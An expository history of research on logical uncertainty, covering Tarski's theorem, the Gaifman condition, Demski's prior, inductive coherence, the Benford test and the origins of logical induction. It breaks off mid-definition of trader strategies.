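Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules out a computable approximation. It states that no formula of arithmetic holds for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. Suppose an algorithm produced estimates $M_n(\varphi)$ that converged to 1 for true sentences and to 0 for false ones. Formulas of arithmetic can describe what any algorithm does, so one of them would express "from some step onwards, the estimate for sentence $x$ stays above 1/2". That formula would hold for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences,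 contrary to Tarski's theorem.

So coherence, the Gaifman condition and computable approximation can't all hold. Coherent probabilities that an algorithm can approach in the limit must violate the Gaifman condition, as Demski's prior does. Hutter and colleagues' construction satisfies the condition, but no algorithm can approach its probabilities over arithmetic.

### A true sentence with probability zero

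A natural repair is to require only that the reasoner's probabilities converge to 1 for true $\Pi_1$ sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, without requiring the Gaifman condition for more complicated sentences. In July 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that this weaker requirement has a strange consequence. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), an algorithm that meets it and satisfies some plausible coherence properties must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true $\Pi_2$ sentences.

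One can construct such a sentence explicitly under three assumptions:

1. The estimates $M_n(\varphi)$ are computable and converge to a limit $P(\varphi)$ for every sentence.
2. Every true $\Pi_1$ sentence has limit 1.
3. If a sentence has limit 1 and the theory proves that it contradicts another, the other has limit 0.

The third assumption is much weaker than coherence. It doesn't even require the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1.

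A sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself by the same technique that lets a program refer to its own code. So there is a sentence $W$ equivalent to the following claim about the algorithm's estimates of $W$ itself:

$$\text{for every } k\ge 1 \text{ there is an } n>k \text{ such that } M_n(W)<\tfrac1k.$$

Since the estimates converge, this amounts to saying that the limiting probability of $W$ is 0.

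Suppose $W$ is false. Then there is some $k$, say 20, such that every estimate of $W$ after the 20th is at least 1/20. "Every estimate of $W$ after the 20th is at least 1/20" is a true $\Pi_1$ sentence, because one can check each estimate by running the algorithm. By the second assumption, it has limit 1. This sentence contradicts $W$, so by the third assumption $W$ has limit 0. But the estimates of $W$ can't converge to 0 while they stay at or above 1/20, so $W$ is true.

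Therefore $W$ is true, so the reasoner's estimates of its probability fall below $1/k$ for every $k$, which means their limit is 0. She ends up completely disbelieving a true sentence because she is good at learning simpler ones.

This also violates the weak form of non-dogmatism that Hutter and colleagues had kept, because $W$ is true of the ordinary numbers, so it should have positive probability. Anyone who wants computable estimates and this minimal consistency must give up either certainty about true $\Pi_1$ sentences or the rule that no true sentence gets probability 0.

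Under full coherence, a similar argument rules out even more. Let $V$ be the sentence "at the first step from which the estimates of $V$ never differ from one another by more than 1/8, the estimate is below 1/2". Because the estimates of $V$ converge, there is a first such step, say the 500th. Then "from the 500th step on, no two estimates of $V$ differ by more than 1/8" is a true $\Pi_1$ sentence. Suppose it had probability 1. Peano arithmetic can prove what the 500th estimate is and that no earlier step qualifies, so together with this sentence it proves or disproves $V$.

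- If the 500th estimate is below 1/2, then $V$ follows, and coherence gives it probability 1. But later estimates never exceed 5/8.
- If the 500th estimate is at least 1/2, then $\neg V$ follows, and coherence gives $V$ probability 0. But later estimates never fall below 3/8.

Both cases are impossible, so every computable approximation with a coherent limit must give some true $\Pi_1$ sentence a limiting probability below 1, even though the theory proves each of its instances. I think this is the more useful result for judging later proposals, because it shows that the Gaifman condition causes trouble even for the simplest universal claims. The logical inductors of 2016 also have coherent limits, so the same restriction applies to them.

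### Truth or provability

Gaifman and Snir already knew in 1982 that the Gaifman condition makes probabilities over arithmetic impossible to define in arithmetic. They were interested in a scientist's beliefs about the world, so they added empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic. Their system holds the ordinary numbers fixed in every interpretation and gives probability 1 to whatever is true in all interpretations. Every truth of arithmetic therefore gets probability 1, and the scientist can be uncertain only about sentences that use the empirical predicates, such as "the fiftieth swan is white".

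Mercier and colleagues prove that no probabilities of this kind are arithmetically definable, meaning that no formula of arithmetic can specify them to arbitrary precision. This is a much stronger result than uncomputability, because formulas of arithmetic can define the limit of any computable approximation and many other things far beyond what algorithms can compute.

Gaifman and Snir avoided this problem by weakening the requirement of definability. They called an assignment definable if its probabilities for statements about individual cases, such as "swan 50 is white and swan 51 is not", are definable, since these determine the probabilities of all other sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that such statements use no arithmetic beyond the numerals. Arithmetic was included to express complicated scientific hypotheses, and no definition within arithmetic can extend the probabilities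 to those hypotheses.

Mercier and colleagues show that one cannot drop just the Gaifman condition and keep the other two rules while those rules refer to the ordinary numbers. If every object in every interpretation is one of 0, 1, 2 and so on, then "some swan is not white" is true exactly when swan 0 is not white, or swan 1 is not, and so on. The interpretations that make it true are the union of a growing series of sets, and the probability of such a union is the limit of the probabilities of the sets. This limit rule is the Gaifman condition for "there is", so anyone who accepts a fixed stock of named objects has already accepted the condition.

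They consider a fixed set of objects perfectly natural for a scientist who makes one observation after another. To avoid the problem, they rewrite both rules in terms of what Peano arithmetic proves, which gives the definition of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues use. The new rules again allow interpretations with nonstandard numbers and no longer imply the Gaifman condition, and computable approximations exist.

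They also ask whether an algorithm could do slightly better than converge, by producing lower bounds that rise towards the correct probability. The reasoner could then say at any moment that the probability is at least, for example, 0.3. They prove that no coherent assignment over arithmetic allows this. Applying such an algorithm to $\neg\varphi$ would also give upper bounds on $P(\varphi)$, since a lower bound of 0.6 on $P(\neg\varphi)$ is an upper bound of 0.4 on $P(\varphi)$. The bounds on both sides would converge to $P(\varphi)$, so the reasoner could compute it to any precision, but no computable $P$ is coherent over Peano arithmetic.

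The following table compares these assignments with the truth-table repair.

| Assignment | Coherent over Peano arithmetic | Gaifman condition | Positive probability for every consistent sentence | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and colleagues' mixture | Yes | Yes | No | Cannot approach it |
| Demski's random theory | Yes | No | Yes | Converge to it |
| Mercier and colleagues' mixture of completed theories | Yes | No | No | Converge to it |
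| Truth tables with fair coins | No | No | Yes | Compute it |

Mercier and colleagues end by looking for a middle ground between the last two rows. One of their suggestions is to require only that someone who has learned $A$ and that $A$ implies $B$ can conclude $B$, instead of requiring certainty about all theorems. This is very close to Garber's clause and, like it, would need further requirements to constrain probabilities before a proof is found.

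### Sentences about their own probabilities

The sentences $W$ and $V$ cause trouble by referring to the estimates that an algorithm gives them. A similar problem arises for a reasoner of unlimited power who can think about her own probabilities. If her language has a symbol for $P$, it can express claims such as "the probability of $\varphi$ is below 0.7". It then also contains a probabilistic version of the liar paradox, a sentence $G$ equivalent to "the probability of $G$ is below 1/2".

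It seems reasonable that she should know her own probabilities, and so know with certainty whether $P(G)$ is below 1/2. But both cases lead to a contradiction. If $P(G)<1/2$, she is certain of what $G$ states and must give $G$ probability 1. If $P(G)\ge 1/2$, she is certain that what $G$ states is false and must give $G$ probability 0.

Tarski had concluded that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether the same is true of probability. Their draft, presented in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), reviews two standard responses to Tarski. One is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only from within a second, richer language. The other is to treat sentences such as the liar as undefined, meaning neither true nor false, but then the language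 cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and many ordinary claims about self-reference become undefined too.

They propose instead that the reasoner know her own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{if } a<P(\varphi)<b,\ \text{ then } P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1.$$

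The corner marks show that the inner expression is a sentence in which the reasoner talks about $\varphi$. If her probability for $\varphi$ is 0.7, she is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but the principle doesn't require her to be certain that it equals 0.7.

This is enough to avoid the paradox. If $P(G)$ were below 1/2, then 1/2 could serve as the upper bound $b$, and she would be certain of $G$. If $P(G)$ were above 1/2, then 1/2 could serve as the lower bound $a$, and she would be certain that $G$ is false. Both cases are contradictory, so $P(G)$ must be exactly 1/2. The principle then applies only to intervals that extend to both sides of 1/2, so she may remain unsure which side her probability is on. She gives "the probability of $G$ is below 1/2" a probability of 1/2, as she must, because that statement is equivalent to $G$.

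One still has to show that a single assignment can meet the principle for all sentences at once. Each candidate $P$ has a set of coherent assignments whose beliefs about $P$ are correct in this approximate sense. A $P$ that belongs to its own set meets the principle, and Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a $P$ exists. The proof doesn't provide a way to compute it.

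MIRI described the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, and the draft argues that very little is lost, since we already treat most meaningful claims as uncertain. The explicit loss is small, because a limited reasoner would not expect to know its own probabilities exactly. But the Gaifman condition is also lost, at least if the theory can prove that any number below 1/2 is below it by at least $1/n$ for some whole number $n$. The reasoner gives probability 1/2 to "the probability of $G$ is below 1/2", and hence at least 1/2 to "for some $n$, the probability of $G$ is below 1/2 by at least $1/n$". Yet for each particular $n$, the reflection principle makes the reasoner certain that the probability of $G$ is not below 1/2 by that much.

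## 2014 to early 2016: two partial solutions that would not combine

By 2014 the usual standard for an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims was that its estimates converge to a coherent limit. A worthless algorithm can meet this standard. For example, one could alter Demski's approximation to give every claim like "the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7" a probability of 0.9 until a calculation settles it, and 1 or 0 afterwards. The limits would still be Demski's, and therefore coherent, but until the calculation finished, the probabilities of the ten claims about a single digit would add up to 9 instead of 1.

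Demski had also required that the $n$th estimate be 1 for every theorem with a proof of length $n$ or less. This requirement doesn't help, because it doesn't constrain a theorem's estimates before the algorithm reaches a proof.

If only the limiting probabilities matter, the sentences a theory can decide are easy, because a search for proofs eventually settles them. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) observe in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* that only the undecidable sentences are then difficult. But someone waiting for a long calculation is asking about a decidable sentence.

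### Judging how soon an algorithm learns

One way to make early estimates count is to ask harder questions as the algorithm runs. Take a sequence of sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ and let $M_n(\varphi_n)$ be the algorithm's $n$th estimate for the $n$th sentence. If the sentences get harder quickly enough, the algorithm cannot settle $\varphi_n by step $n$, so the limit of $M_n(\varphi_n)$ depends entirely on estimates made before the answer is known. On a sequence of sentences about sufficiently remote digits of pi, the altered algorithm gives 0.9 every time, and its error persists in the limit.

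Garrabrant's series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) suggested using such sequences to extend coherence. The estimates would have to respect logical relations between sentences on the way to the limit as well as in the limit. He called this "uniform coherence". It became "inductive coherence" in the 2016 paper of that name.

The definition uses sequences that a fast program can list, meaning that it reaches the $n$th sentence after a number of steps polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. An approximation $M$ is inductively coherent if it satisfies three clauses:

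1. **Contradiction:** $M_n(\bot)$ converges to 0, where $\bot$ is a contradiction such as 0=1.
2. **Chain:** if a fast program lists $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ and the theory proves that each sentence implies the next, then $M_n(\varphi_n)$ converges.
3. **Partition:** if fast programs list three sequences $\varphi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$, and for every $n$ the theory proves that exactly one of the three sentences is true, then $M_n(\varphi_n)+M_n(\psi_n)+M_n(\chi_n)$ converges to 1.

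The partition clause does most of the work. Suppose a fast program lists nothing but theorems. Let $\varphi_n$ be the $n$th theorem, and let $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ both be $\bot$. Exactly one of the three is true, so their estimates add up to 1 in the limit. By the contradiction clause, the estimates for $\bot$ vanish, which leaves

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}M_n(\varphi_n)=1.$$

This holds even if the length of the shortest proof of $\varphi_n$ grows far faster than $n$. For example, suppose a program takes longer and longer to finish as its input grows, but a programmer can see that it always doubles its result before printing it, so every output is even. If the program finishes on every input, she can quickly list the true claims "the output on input $n$ is even". An inductively coherent algorithm must become confident of these claims about as early as she can write them down, without waiting for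 the program to finish.

The same method works for equivalent sentences. If the theory proves each $\varphi_n$ equivalent to $\psi_n$, then both $\{\varphi_n,\neg\varphi_n,\bot\}$ and $\{\psi_n,\neg\varphi_n,\bot\}$ contain exactly one true sentence. Subtracting one set's sum of estimates from the other's shows that the estimates for $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n$ approach each other. A program that prints the same sentence forever is fast, so the clauses also apply to single sentences and yield both rules of coherence for the limits.

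The chain clause looks odd by comparison. One external reviewer in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), compiled by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked why anyone should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The clause is useful for infinite lists of mutually exclusive claims. Let $\psi_n$ be the claim that at least one of the first $n$ is true. Each $\psi_n$ implies the next, so $M_n(\psi_n)$ converges. $M_n(\psi_{n-1})$ converges to the same value, as applying the clause to a list that alternates between the two shows. Exactly one of "$\psi_{n-1}$", "the $n$th claim" and "not $\psi_n$" is true, so the $n$th claim's estimate must shrink to 0. It should, because infinitely many exclusive claims can't all keep a fixed share of the probability. The reviewer's broader complaint, that nothing singles out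 these clauses as the right ones, is harder to answer.

### Accepting a whole list at once

Garrabrant and colleagues prove in *Inductive Coherence* that a modified version of Demski's prior satisfies the definition. Garrabrant credits the original proof mainly to his co-author Benya Fallenstein.

Like Demski's original, the modified prior builds a theory from random programs, whose code it generates by coin tosses. Each program now prints a possibly endless list of sentences. The procedure accepts the whole list if it contradicts nothing accepted so far, and otherwise rejects all of it. Step $n$ of the computable version draws $2^n$ programs, runs each for $2^n$ steps, and looks for contradictions with proofs of length up to $2^n$. It also rejects a set of sentences if adding some further sentence leads to a contradiction that the search can find, and so does adding its negation. The estimate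 $M_n(\varphi)$ is the chance that $\varphi$ is among the accepted sentences.

Suppose a program with a 20-bit code lists theorems $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$. Each draw produces this program with a probability of about one in a million, so by step 30, with about a billion draws, it has almost certainly come up, on average about a thousand times. It can be kept out only if an earlier program has added something to the collection that contradicts a theorem. Any such earlier program also contradicts the axioms, and a long enough search finds the contradiction. So for large $n$ the procedure almost certainly accepts the list. Because it accepts or rejects lists as a whole, it then accepts the $n$th theorem too, even if that theorem's own proof is much too long for the search to find.

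The partition clause takes a little more work. "Exactly one of $\varphi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true" is a theorem for every $n$, and a short program lists these theorems, so the procedure eventually accepts them. Once the coin tosses have supplied $n$, another short program prints just $\varphi_n$, and similar programs print $\neg\varphi_n$ and the remaining sentences. Writing down $n$ takes only about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so $2^n$ draws are easily enough to produce all of these programs. The extra consistency check prevents the procedure from rejecting both a sentence and its negation, so it accepts exactly one of $\varphi_n$ and $\neg\varphi_n$, and likewise for the other pairs. Since it also accepts the theorem, exactly one of the three sentences ends up in the collection. Their probabilities are averages over the coin tosses, so they add up to 1.

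The proof of the chain clause divides complete theories by whether some $\varphi_k$ is the first true sentence in the chain, with all later ones also true, or none is true. For each case, there is a program that lists the correct verdicts. Given that case, the procedure becomes almost certain to accept the list, so the estimates converge within each case, and so does their average.

"Early" here refers to the step number, not to running time. To compute $M_n(\varphi)$ exactly, the algorithm has to consider every outcome of $2^n$ sequences of $2^n$ coin tosses. At step 5 there are already $2^{1024}$ outcomes, or about $10^{308}$. The external reviewer who asked about the chain clause noted this double-exponential running time and guessed that any inductively coherent algorithm would be about as slow. Running the program in question would often be quicker. The theorem still has content for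 sequences whose proofs grow even faster, but it doesn't help when computing time is limited.

The same reviewer suspected that no procedure can determine how close an estimate is to its limit, and saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs. A second external reviewer wanted a natural example in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. The most natural example in this subject is a remote digit of pi, but inductive coherence doesn't give a sensible probability for it.

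### The Benford test

The second line of work began with frequencies. In many collections of numbers, smaller first digits are more common. According to Benford's law, the digit $d$ comes first with frequency $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$, so about 30.1% of the numbers start with a 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law, because the fractional parts of the multiples of $\log_{10}3$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a power of 3 starts with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below $\log_{10}2$.

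Garrabrant, Bhaskar and their co-authors consider a very fast-growing sequence of powers of 3, written $3\uparrow^n3$. Its first member is $3^3=27$ and its second is $3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of exponents, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, with about 7.6 trillion threes. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. The best quick estimate of the probability that this digit is 1 is 0.301, the same as for an ordinary power of 3.

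In the Benford test, an algorithm receives the number $N$ of a sentence in a list of all sentences of set theory and has to return a probability $M(N)$ within a time limit that depends on $N$. It passes if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}M(s_n)=\log_{10}2\approx0.30103,$$

where $s_n$ is the number of the sentence "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n3$ is a 1". The algorithm gives each sentence a single probability and never revises it, so the limit runs over sentences and not over repeated estimates of one sentence.

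An algorithm could pass by having the number 0.301 written into its code. The generalised test rules this out by requiring the right limit for every sequence whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. To define "look like", Garrabrant and colleagues consider an infinite set $S$ of decidable sentences that a fast program can recognise. A second fast program $W$, with a code of $k$ bits, tries to pick out members of $S$ that are true unusually often or unusually rarely. $S$ is an irreducible pattern with probability $p$ if there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $W$, the fraction of true sentences among the first $m$ that it picks differs from $p$ by less than

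$$c\,k\,\frac{\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt m}.$$

If we ignore $c$ and $k$ and use natural logarithms, this margin is about 1.5 percentage points for ten thousand sentences and 0.16 for a million. Tosses of a biased coin would stay within such a margin with probability 1. A sequence that alternates between true and false sentences would exceed it, because a very short program can pick out the true ones.

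Nobody has proved that the first digits of $3\uparrow^n3$ form an irreducible pattern, or even that they follow Benford's law. This matters little, because the generalised test is precisely defined without this example, and any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows the law would serve in its place.

### Why the obvious learning method fails

An obvious candidate is to predict with algorithmic probability, Ray Solomonoff's theory, on which Demski had modeled his prior. In June 2015 Garrabrant described a time-limited version. To guess the $N$th bit of a slow computation, it first runs the computation for a while to get some early bits, far fewer than $N$. It then draws random programs, favoring short ones, until one reproduces all those early bits within the time limit, and it uses that program's guess for bit $N$. The programs may themselves use randomness.

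There seemed to be a good argument that this would work. Any program that gives the wrong probabilities on the Benford sentences has a slightly longer variant that gives the right ones and keeps all other probabilities the same. As the number of known answers grows, the variant's advantage eventually outweighs its extra length.

The argument goes wrong because a program survives only if it gets all the bits right together. Garrabrant illustrated the problem in July 2015 with a function $f$ whose values are 0 or 1. Computing $f(n)$ takes about $2^n$ steps, and to any faster method $f$ looks like a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. The sequence to predict is

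$$E(2k)=f(2k),\qquad E(2k+1)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } f(2k+1)\ne f(10^k),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Positions 201 and $10^{100}$ both belong to $k=100$. A program that may use $n^2$ steps at position $n$ has about 40,000 steps at position 201, far too few to compute $f(201)$. It can only treat $f(201)$ and $f(10^{100})$ as two tosses of the coin, which differ with probability $2\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac23=\frac49$. At position $10^{100}$ it has enough time to compute $f(201)$, but still can't compute $f(10^{100})$. The right probability there is 1/3.

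If $f(201)$ is 0, then $E(201)$ equals $E(10^{100})$, so a program that guesses differently at the two positions must be wrong at one of them. The programs most likely to survive therefore repeat at position $10^{100}$ whatever they guessed at position 201, and output 1 with probability 4/9. If $f(201)$ is 1, they output the opposite of their earlier guess, which gives 5/9. The prediction at powers of 10 keeps switching between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles at 1/3. A guess made at position 201 without knowing the answer shouldn't affect the later prediction.

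Garrabrant had no formal proof that the method fails on the full list of mathematical sentences. In the comments on his June post, he relied on a restricted list where the argument seems to work, and pointed out that nothing in the code depends on which list it has to predict. He also suspected the same problem in every method that scores programs by their total number of right answers and then chooses by score and simplicity.

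### Searching for a reference class

The algorithm that passes never gives a program credit for agreeing with its own earlier guesses. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, the conference version of the 2015 paper, that the algorithm looks for a reference class containing the sentence and uses the frequency of truth in that class. An insurer does much the same when estimating a driver's risk from the accident rate of similar drivers, and both face the difficulty of deciding which cases count as similar.

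It tries every probability $P$ from a fine grid. For each one, it considers a program $X$ that proposes a reference class and a program $Y$ that proposes a class meant to expose $P$ as wrong. The sentence must belong to both classes. The algorithm counts the sentences that belong to both and that it can settle in the time available. If there are $Q$ of them and a fraction $F$ are true, the score is

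$$\max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt Q}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the length of a program in bits. A low score means that $X$ is simple and that the observed frequency is close to $P$. For each $Y$, the algorithm chooses the $X$ with the lowest score, and it then takes the worst result over all $Y$. It outputs the $P$ for which this worst result is lowest.

Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability 0.301. If $P$ is about 0.301, $X$ can be the program that recognises the pattern, and by the definition of irreducibility no $Y$ can push the score above a fixed constant. If $P$ is 0.5, $Y$ can be the program that recognises the pattern. Whatever simple class $X$ recognises, about 30.1% of the sentences it shares with the pattern are true. With a $Y$ of 10 bits, the second part of the score is then about 1.3 for ten thousand settled sentences and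 12 for a million, and it keeps growing. A complicated $X$ doesn't help, because its length alone makes the score large. For large enough $N$, every value of $P$ that differs noticeably from 0.301 therefore scores worse than 0.301.

This completely solves the generalised test, although the algorithm is far too slow to use. It may take about $N^4\log T(N)$ times as long as the programs it searches through, where $T(N)$ is their time limit. But Garrabrant and colleagues say the main drawback is that they did not try to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit.

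Because the algorithm answers only once for each sentence, one can define such a limit by asking it about a series of equivalent sentences, starting with $\psi$, then $\psi$ with two negations, then with four, and so on. The answers approach 1 if $\psi$ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. If $\psi$ is undecidable, nobody knew whether they converge. The 2015 paper leaves open whether any algorithm can pass the generalised test and also have a coherent limit in this sense.

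### When the answers arrive later and later

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, approach frequencies from machine learning. A learner predicts a sequence of outcomes using the predictions of a collection of forecasters. It finds out how well the forecasters did only after a delay, and the delays grow without limit, as they do when each computation takes longer than the last. They study outcomes that really are random, because it isn't obvious what the "correct" probability of a settled mathematical fact is.

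The usual goal in this field is that the learner's average loss should not stay above that of the best forecaster, chosen with hindsight. Garrabrant and his co-authors show that this is impossible in general. Suppose an environment tosses a series of fair coins and counts the first result once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. The learner must make all its predictions about each coin before seeing how that coin fell. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0.

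The only sensible prediction is 1/2, which loses 1/4 each time, or about 278 after four coins (1,111 predictions). If the fourth coin landed heads, a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has lost at most 111. If it landed tails, the same is true of a gambler who always predicts tails. After every coin, one of these two gamblers is ahead of the forecaster who predicts 1/2 by at least 15% of the number of predictions so far. No other strategy can avoid this kind of defeat, because it would have to favor the correct side on every toss of a fair coin. Giving later predictions less weight helps in this environment, but fails in one that counts the $k$th coin $10^{10^k}$ times.

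An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy doubted the argument because always predicting 1/2 gives the lowest expected loss. That is true, but it doesn't refute the result as stated, because the paper's definition finds the forecaster with the lowest loss in each possible run before averaging over runs, and in every run some gambler is lucky. The problem disappears in this example if one averages first and compares afterwards, as the reviewer preferred, so the impossibility depends on the paper's demanding standard of comparison.

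The positive result is an algorithm called EvOp. It compares two forecasters only on predictions where they noticeably disagree, and it waits for the outcome of one such prediction before choosing the next. Each coin then counts only once, however often the environment repeats it. The sensible forecaster loses 1/4 per coin and a gambler loses 1/2 on average, so the gamblers fall behind. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that EvOp's predictions on a subsequence converge to the best possible ones if some forecaster in the collection makes those best predictions and their outcomes eventually arrive.

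EvOp can take extraordinarily long to converge. In the coin example, it needs about $10^{19}$ predictions to make 20 comparisons. The general bound grows by applying the delay function repeatedly, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that even "weak" is an understatement for it. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the best available forecaster is merely good.

More importantly for logical uncertainty, the theorem is about random outcomes, and mathematics isn't random. Applying it to mathematics would require defining what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to every polynomial-time forecaster. They expected the method to carry over but had no satisfactory definition.

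Both reviewers were harsh about this paper. One thought its conclusions added very little and that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other considered the negative result trivial, though new, and found several gaps in the proof of the positive result, but expected that considerable effort could fix them. This reviewer also thought it nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the original question arises from a lack of it. Another version of the paper handles one of the gaps as the reviewer suggested, by treating each possible number of comparisons separately.

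### Why neither half supplied the other

Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect that an inductively coherent algorithm would give probability 1/10 to each possible value of the $10^n$th digit of pi. For each $n$, exactly one of the ten claims about that digit is true, and the partition clause extends from three sequences to any fixed number, so the ten estimates must add up to 1 in the limit. But the clauses concern only what the theory can prove, and it doesn't prove that any digit is more or less likely than another.

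The Benford test has the opposite gap, although it does cover some logical relationships. Any infinite set of theorems that a fast program can recognise is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so an algorithm that passes the generalised test also becomes confident of listable theorems. These can include "exactly one of $\varphi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true". But passing the test doesn't force the probabilities of the three sentences to add up to 1 unless each sequence looks like a biased coin on its own. The test also places no condition on undecidable sentences. EvOp has a similar limitation, and nobody had reason to expect it to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1.

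Simple combinations don't work either. Averaging the two algorithms' probabilities fails both requirements, because half of each algorithm's error remains. The requirements don't conflict, since passing the Benford test depends only on decidable sentences, while a coherent limit is difficult to achieve only for undecidable ones. But an algorithm can't apply the reference-class method to decidable sentences and Demski's prior to undecidable ones because, as Garrabrant pointed out, no method can determine which sentences are undecidable.

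On 21 April 2016 MIRI announced *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays together in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, describing them as perhaps its most significant results of the past year. MIRI said the work had separated two ideas of good reasoning, one about logical relations between claims and the other about how often similar claims are true. The methods for one did not seem to help with the other, and the two solutions appeared "quite difficult to reconcile". They also differed in form, since one came from attempts to unify logic with probability and the other from online learning. MIRI left open whether a single algorithm could have both properties.

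One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers did not expect much from inductive coherence itself but thought the difficulty of reconciling the two ideas might be the more interesting finding. In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published a criterion that yields both properties without listing either as a requirement.

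## 2016: a market that no efficient trader can exploit

An algorithm that fails the Benford test makes different mistakes from one whose estimates have no coherent limit, but a gambler can make money by betting against either. The logical induction criterion builds on this observation.

### How the two halves came together

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant traces the goal of solving both halves with one algorithm to the spring and summer of 2015. That November he found a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test using sleeping experts, a machine learning technique that combines forecasts from many experts and lets each one abstain on any day. An expert that only forecasts digits of pi, for example, can abstain from questions about primes. He also noticed that experts with access to the combined forecast hardly need a separate option to abstain, because they can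 repeat that forecast instead.

In December he made the Benford test harder, so that his own algorithm failed it. He hoped this would bring him closer to coherent limits. In January 2016 he solved the harder version using a lemma by his colleague Jessica Taylor, and they began writing a paper, apparently the one on delayed feedback that MIRI announced in April.

In February, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that passing the Benford test and having a coherent limit were special cases of one condition. The condition is that no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees the probabilities each day and bets whenever they like can reach infinite returns. One type of gambler profits if the probabilities fail the Benford test, and another profits if they have no coherent limit. Taylor was the first to suggest that the gamblers' bets should vary continuously with the probabilities. On the same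 day, she and Garrabrant showed that there is a market no such gambler can exploit, and that any such market meets both requirements. They spent the next six months mostly tidying the theory, since their first algorithm already had nearly all the properties they later published.

This seems to conflict with MIRI's statement of 21 April 2016, which still presented the problem as open. Garrabrant recalls that for much of this period the group had not decided whether to make the result public, so the April statement probably described the published state of the question, about two months after the group had privately answered it. The February date is a recollection, and the post gave a different one until a reader suggested that February was more likely. In *New paper*, its September 2016 announcement, MIRI says the criterion came out of Garrabrant's attempts to solve "an open problem we spoke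 about six months ago", but doesn't date the solution.

The history doesn't mention Dutch books. A reader who thought the idea of a market was the least expected step in the story asked how much Dutch books had suggested it, and the comments contain only a guess that they were very important. In their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call Dutch book arguments a key inspiration. The two accounts are compatible, since the gambler who profits from an incoherent limit repeatedly makes the same bets as de Finetti's bookmaker.

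### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A market is a sequence $P_1,P_2,\dots$ in which $P_n(\varphi)$, a fraction between 0 and 1, is the price of the sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$. A single algorithm must compute all the prices. They correspond to the estimates $M_n(\varphi)$ of a computable approximation, except that the definition doesn't assume they converge. If $P_n(\varphi)=0.75$, a trader can buy or sell any number of shares in $\varphi$ on day $n$ for 75 cents each. A share is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. Traders can sell shares they don't own, and for each they receive 75 cents and owe a dollar if $\varphi$ is true.

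Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column every day. She has to write her probabilities down, which separates what she believes from what she could work out with more time. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fifteen ones is.

A deductive process is an algorithm that publishes theorems in a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq\cdots$. For Peano arithmetic, $D_n$ could contain every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is like a public database of machine-checked proofs, and the reasoner is like someone who tries to guess what will appear there.

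A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in $D_n$ true. Garber used the same standard for his calculator, except that here the list of established facts grows every day. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 3 and a 7 can remain plausible until the published theorems rule it out. Even the rules for "for every" and "there is" have to appear in $D_n$ before they exclude any worlds. In the long run, the only worlds left are those consistent with the whole theory.

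The phrase "however things turn out", which caused trouble for the original betting argument, thus has a definite meaning on each day, namely "in every world that is still plausible". Which worlds are plausible depends only on the published theorems, whereas Hacking's version depended on what the person knows.

### What a trader may do

On day $n$ a trader submits a trading strategy of the form

$$T_n=\xi_1\cdot\big(\varphi_1-P_n(\varphi_1)\big)+\dots+\xi_k\cdot\big(\varphi_k-P_n(\varphi_k)\big).$$

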